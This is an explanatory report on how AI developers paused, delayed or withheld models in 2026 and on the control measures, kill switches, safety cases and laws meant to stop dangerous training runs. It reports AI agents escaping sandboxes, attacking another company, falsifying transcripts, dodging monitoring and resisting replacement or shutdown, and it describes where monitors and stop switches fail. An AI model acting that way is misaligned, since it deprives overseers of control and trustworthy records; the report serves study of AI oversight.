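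When testers find flaws almost everywhere they look, they have probably missed others. Finding fewer flaws in later rounds of testing would be better evidence of security, and OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep testing.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, separate from those OpenAI found during its pause. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not verified the fixes, according to Mint. The flaws matter to the restart because OpenAI was relying on its monitors to catch whatever its barriers failed to stop.

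The company had also not finished writing its own standard for restarting. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still building towards that standard.

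### A new model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

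This case comes closer than any other in 2026 to what the shutdown claim predicts. Staff saw a fault in a test system, people with authority listened, and the company gave up a sellable product before any customer had used it. No disaster forced the decision, although the July attack and the September escape must have made everyone at OpenAI more alert to this kind of fault.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was still a limited step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives it as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards, which sounds more like a delay than a final rejection. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version before the later stages of training, to train it further. The series also became more capable after that version was shelved, as the company has since built GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster than GPT-6 Astra in AISI's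 hardest hacking test.

Meta's case is similar but less well documented. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned this while arguing that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay before training

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of a new model's pretraining, the first and largest part of training, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The delay is therefore more like the biologists' decision not to build mirror life than like shutting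 down a prototype that has misbehaved, except that Anthropic still intends to build the model.

Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that staff fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, and that the company postponed its employees' full use of one frontier model.

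Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can start immediately. Amodei wants to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can study them, and two weeks gives researchers at least a short time to look for problems.

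Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and Amodei expects them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, points out that the public has only Anthropic's word that a delay took place, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The blogger still believes it did. Anthropic had reportedly already told investors, in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

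### What happened to the weights

In its strong form, the shutdown claim is that researchers would shut down or destroy a dangerous prototype. Judging by developers' public statements, none of them destroyed one in 2026. OpenAI "quarantined" the weights of the model that led the July attack, and the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly went back into training.

Developers have good reasons not to delete a dangerous model immediately. Investigators can run it again in controlled conditions to find out why it misbehaved and check whether a proposed fix would have worked, which may keep the developer from repeating the failure in its next model. Without the model, investigators would have only its records, and in July agents had falsified some of those.

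Stored weights remain a risk because someone could steal them, or a later manager could decide that the danger had been exaggerated and redeploy the model. Anthropic delayed its next model partly because it thought its protection against theft was inadequate, and a quarantined model needs at least as much protection as a new one.

Anthropic has gone further and made preservation its policy. In November 2025 it committed to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons:

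- some users value a particular model and lose something when it disappears;
- researchers may want to compare old models with new ones;
- models might have interests that matter morally, though this is very uncertain;
- in tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, and preserving their weights might make replacement less of a provocation.

If a model is less likely to resist being switched off when its weights will survive, Anthropic's promise to keep them makes it easier to stop a run or withdraw a model. But under the same promise, Anthropic could not destroy a released model, even one that later turned out to be dangerous. Since the promise covers released models, it would not by itself prevent Anthropic from deleting a prototype that had failed its tests.

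Deleting a dangerous model would also achieve less than it seems to, because the developer could still train a similar one. Keeping the model stored and unused may be nearly as safe if the security is good, and what the developer builds next probably matters more than whether it deletes or stores the old model.

### Money, rivals and the trouble of isolation

Amodei thinks a six-week delay is very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would give up almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, or about an eighth of a one-year lead over a Chinese rival.

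The rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the chatbot and while OpenAI was working on its defences. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, while it was holding back its next training run. A company can keep selling finished models while it delays a future one, which makes the delay easier to bear.

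In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom on safety. His company, Anthropic, has faced more of these incentives since 19 November, when it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and became answerable to new shareholders. UNN sees the effect of this pressure in the waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. A company acting alone has an ordinary competitive reason to choose a shorter period than it would accept if its rivals also had to wait.

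The delay did not clearly hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement may have had little to do with the rise. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them. If the prospectus did disclose the delay in October, investors had already bought $81 billion of shares with that information available. Either they thought the delay was too short to matter, or they valued a more careful company.

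Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In the longest case, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. He estimated in October that the delay probably lost Anthropic a large part of a several-month lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the record mixed because Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

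Isolating AI systems also makes research harder, because researchers need to reach the systems they study. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He doubted that the added safety would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. A security engineer at OpenAI, writing anonymously in September, described the same problem. He wrote that training draws on many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. He also wrote that nearly every time he posted about this, five to ten people replied that the company should just unplug its models from the internet.

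What those people wanted was closer to what OpenAI did than the engineer's complaint suggests. OpenAI gave the models a copy of the web, which was cheaper than moving its staff to Iowa. Anthropic had begun restricting internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. Adler's objection still helps explain why OpenAI had kept some connections open after July. Each connection was useful to somebody, though almost all of them turned out to have a flaw.

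### Did the developers really stop?

OpenAI paused frontier training for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. This overstates how much work stopped, because the August pause did not cover smaller runs. Pausing was still a large sacrifice for a company in a close race, and sceptics in 2025 had little reason to expect it. OpenAI also moved staff to security work and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These facts are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible.

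The timing of OpenAI's two training pauses is less encouraging, because each followed an escape. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The shelved model and Anthropic's delay are better evidence that researchers would act before a dangerous system did, because neither involved a system that had already done harm outside the company. But both came after a summer in which other systems had done such harm. They suggest that developers can learn to stop earlier after an alarming incident, which would be enough if every first incident were as mild as these.

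The pauses were also too short to do much to slow the arrival of more capable systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the remaining 46 weeks would still bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old speed. A pause can, however, give people time to repair a particular weakness.

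The pauses gave OpenAI time to strengthen the barriers around its models, and it had started training them to stop safely when a task is impossible. But it restarted without being confident that the models would no longer try to get out. In November it still described the alignment of models in training as too uncertain to rely on, and said that it depended heavily on sandboxes and security instead. Restarting on that basis is defensible if the barriers hold. Biologists agreed on similar precautions at Asilomar, but they could also make their bacteria weaker, whereas AI developers are making their models stronger.

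A developer that decides for itself when to restart can restart too early, particularly when a rival has just released a new model. OpenAI ended its pauses on its own judgment, and in January Anthropic will make the same kind of decision about its next model. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is not good enough by then.

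## Promises, emergency procedures and laws for stopping AI development

In January, Anthropic will decide under its own rules whether to start training its next model, without needing a regulator's permission. Since 2023, leading developers have published policies on when they would hold a model back, and in 2026 OpenAI added emergency procedures for stopping a training run. Governments have also gained some powers, mostly over models already on the market.

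### Dangerous abilities as grounds for a halt

A typical company policy sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as great skill at hacking. If a new model crosses the threshold in the company's tests, work may continue only with certain safeguards. The developer doesn't have to catch the system misbehaving first. Even a system that hid its goals could trigger a halt, unless it also hid its abilities.

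OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" during development, the company must have safeguards in place while it continues developing the model, even if it never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

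That committee is the closest thing OpenAI has to an independent check, and it can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations. But the power to halt releases would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it.

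The Critical threshold had its first real use in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it meets either of two tests:

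- it can find serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the company's highest threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Before then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened those safeguards. Crossing the threshold therefore delayed the model's development but did not stop it. The framework allowed this because it requires sufficient safeguards and lets OpenAI judge when it has them.

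A model can also do harm without being designated as Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that designation, so the model that broke into another company in July did not have it at the time. A developer could lower the threshold for the designation, but it would then have to apply its most expensive precautions to many more models.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI in promising to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pausing if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. Some outsiders took this to mean that Anthropic would stop even if it had to stop alone.

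In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic publishes safety plans and reports on the risks of its models, but it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and presents the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

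A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable systems, and the world may be no safer. But every company in a close race can use this argument, and it is strongest when the race is closest. A promise that depends on having a lead gives the least protection when several developers reach a dangerous ability at about the same time.

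The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He also complains that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. But he credits the old policy with improving safeguards and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that a company can pause without having promised to. The promise was meant for the harder case in which the company would rather continue. OpenAI still makes such a promise. In a September statement on AI policy, it pledged to slow or stop work on systems that it "cannot sufficiently safeguard" when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. As with the Critical threshold, OpenAI itself decides when the risk is unacceptable.

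### Permission to continue

Most of these policies let work continue until somebody objects, but OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September would require written evidence of safety before a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model could continue. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the evidence, and OpenAI recommends that each be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the evidence, and for any accident, in their performance reviews.

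Giving each reviewer a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most worried person decides instead of the most optimistic. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If each also has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound run, they will block about 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³). Real reviewers work for the same company and read the same document, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes and all miss a fatal flaw more than 2.7% of the time.

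Some of the other recommendations respond to what went wrong in July. Agents had falsified transcripts, so OpenAI proposes storing records so that nobody can alter them. It also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises a test and block the run if this reaches a set level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or release.

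OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second held, but detecting the access without stopping it was not enough.

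A safety case can still be useful after it fails. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could see which one was wrong and pause other runs that relied on it. Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft know from long experience how the parts behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that AI is harder because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI says its advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often it does.

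### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

A run that has permission to start may still have to stop in the middle of the night. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure that the company introduced in August for such emergencies:

1. Automatic monitoring picks out worrying activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
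2. If an agent has probably crossed an important security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once, at any hour.
3. Unless those teams can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The third step rightly requires people who want to continue to prove that nothing is wrong. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The step also gives an engineer on duty a reason to stop a valuable run without waiting for an executive to agree.

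If each step took as long as the rule allows, a dangerous agent could keep working for about an hour after monitoring detected it. The July agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a response within an hour would probably have limited that attack, but a faster agent could do most of its damage before staff stopped it.

In its August technical report, OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet three days before the break-in began. But OpenAI is judging its own system against an attack it had already studied. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. In June, staff received an alarm and let the run continue, and the 30-minute rule is meant to change that response.

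The rule was about a month old when the agent escaped on 20 September, yet nobody ended the run for about two and a half hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the alert had the highest priority, the rule already required a pause, because confusion after 30 minutes is a reason to pause. The staff seem to have assumed that the run was allowed to continue because it had not stopped automatically.

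### A switch outside the run

OpenAI announced a central service called Control Room on 9 November. Before a model can produce any output for a research job, Control Room must confirm that the job still has permission. If someone cancels that permission, the model can produce nothing more for the job. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that stopping a job's output takes at most 35 seconds, and that every job has to wait if Control Room breaks down. Jobs that use agents must also have an approved safety case.

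This is an improvement on the shutdown experiments of 2025, in which models could tamper with a switch on their own computer. Here the stop doesn't depend on the model's obedience or on the job's code. But the switch has to stay out of the agents' reach, and in July OpenAI's agents took control of another internal service that thousands of jobs relied on.

Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already done. The agent may have installed a program on somebody else's computer or copied its weights to a machine that OpenAI doesn't run, and either could keep running after the shutdown. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job, or how often it did so by mistake.

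Even a low rate of false alarms matters because dangerous jobs are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs, ten of them dangerous, and its monitoring catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless jobs. Staff would receive about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. If they spent the full half hour on each, they would spend about 500 hours, mostly on harmless jobs, and would learn to expect false alarms.

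The developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitoring less sensitive, which risks missing something, or by paying for a closer look at each case. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It also warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A company pressed by impatient customers and researchers will be tempted to make its monitoring less sensitive, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

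### What governments can order

Public authorities could in principle take the decision away from the company, but in Europe and the United States they have so far gained more power to demand information than to stop anything.

| Rule | Before release | After release | Express power to stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Companies must notify the Commission of the largest models | The Commission can demand access and safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines | No |
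| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Companies must publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | Companies must report serious incidents; the state can seek fines | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Companies must publish a safety framework | Companies must report serious incidents; the state can seek fines | No |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The same promises apply | No, and it has no legal force |

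The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can evaluate a model, require its maker to reduce a serious risk, and order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. But the EU AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the July breach.

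California's law does cover some of what happens inside a company. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks that could come from using their own models internally. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. A company can also face a penalty for breaking its published safety framework, which makes the voluntary promises in it partly enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer can therefore remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

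The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in November. For companies of this size, the law works mainly through publicity and the fear of lawsuits.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, has a similar limit. It covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Those cases include the ones that matter most for the shutdown claim, but OpenAI first has to recognise them.

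A judge could also forbid particular work as part of a lawsuit, such as the one California and other states have brought against OpenAI. But a lawsuit takes months, which is far too slow to interrupt a run. To stop a dangerous run in time, an authority would need inspectors inside the company or its own line to something like Control Room, and none of the rules in the table provides either.

### Why one company's halt isn't enough

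Even a perfect procedure at OpenAI would stop AI development only at OpenAI. The company made this complaint itself in its proposals of late November, where it described its pauses as costly choices that it made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Whether rivals would stop too depends partly on what a company gains by carrying on alone. In a simple example, two developers can each pause or continue. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, while a company that pauses alone gets 0. If continuing alone is worth 2, because a dangerous system would hurt its maker as well, each company does best to pause as long as it is confident that the other will. Inspectors who could provide that confidence might be enough to get both to pause. If continuing alone is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market, each company does better to continue whatever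 the other does. A penalty would then have to be greater than 1 to make pausing the better choice.

People who trust developers to act together usually have the first situation in mind, and people who want laws with large fines have the second. The real payoffs probably differ between companies, and a company's view of them may change as it takes on investors and debt.

A company can take the modest step of matching its rivals' restraint. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. The leader gives up little by making such an offer, which also rewards the company that stopped. But Google and Anthropic both released new models within about six weeks.

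Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could give companies a shared definition of an adequate safeguard. But an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to accusations that the large companies are slowing AI progress. A public authority would be better placed to set a common pace because it doesn't sell AI models.

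AI is harder to stop once its weights are published. Chinese companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than a year behind American ones, publish the weights of many of their best models. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model and its developer withdraws it, a model with the same ability could be free to download within about a year. Nobody could then pause every copy. OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models. Critics of limits on publishing weights reply that a ban would lose real benefits, because open models let independent researchers study AI and keep a few companies from controlling it.

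### Plans for slowing or stopping together

Amodei proposes slowing frontier AI development without halting it. In September he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace of development, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In November Amodei also proposed legislation, including a compulsory version of Anthropic's waiting period.

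Evaluators inside the company would fill a gap in the present laws, because they could see a test system long before release. The waiting period gives less support to the claim that researchers would shut down a dangerous system before it could act in the world, because it begins when training ends, and OpenAI's agents escaped in September during training. It would also bind only companies in countries that adopt it, and in late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

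A few hours after Amodei published his proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a system with the right goals if they could no longer understand what it was doing. Before passing each agreed level of capability, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first level, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds gets harder as models improve. The limits could rise as safety techniques became more trustworthy.

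Deciding when a model has reached the limit is difficult. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits, so for now a company could exceed one without penalty.

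MIRI wants governments to go much further. Its researchers propose that countries, led by the United States and China, build an international "off switch", meaning the laws, inspections and technical controls needed to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. The countries would then use it to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do so safely. The plan relies on advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can make. Training a frontier model takes so many of these chips, and so much electricity, that a large data centre is hard to hide.

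This is the only plan that would fully meet the fifth condition, and it is also the hardest to carry out. The two countries would have to trust each other's inspectors with some of their most valuable secrets. Better training methods let developers do more with fewer chips, so the limits would have to tighten over time to cover smaller and smaller computers. A body with the power to enforce those limits could abuse it. Amodei rejects a general halt. MIRI's researchers would answer that a delay in AI's benefits is worth accepting if the alternative is extinction, so much of the disagreement depends on how likely each side thinks extinction is.

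Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect rivalry between states to restrain AI development. In 2025 they argued that no great power would let another gain a decisive advantage through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. Because each side would know this, neither would try to gain such an advantage. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt, who once trusted humans to notice a dangerous AI, now expects a hostile government to be watching too.

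The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in an important respect because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a rival would have to judge from outside how capable a model was and how soon it would become decisive. Even AISI and METR have run short of tests that are hard enough. A state could attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Sabotage might also only pause a project, as engineers do when they stop a run, since the victim could keep a copy of the weights and start again somewhere better protected. Above all, states would be responding to a rival's power, not to how a prototype behaved. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep its most advanced test systems secret, including from the outside researchers most likely to notice that one of them was dangerous.
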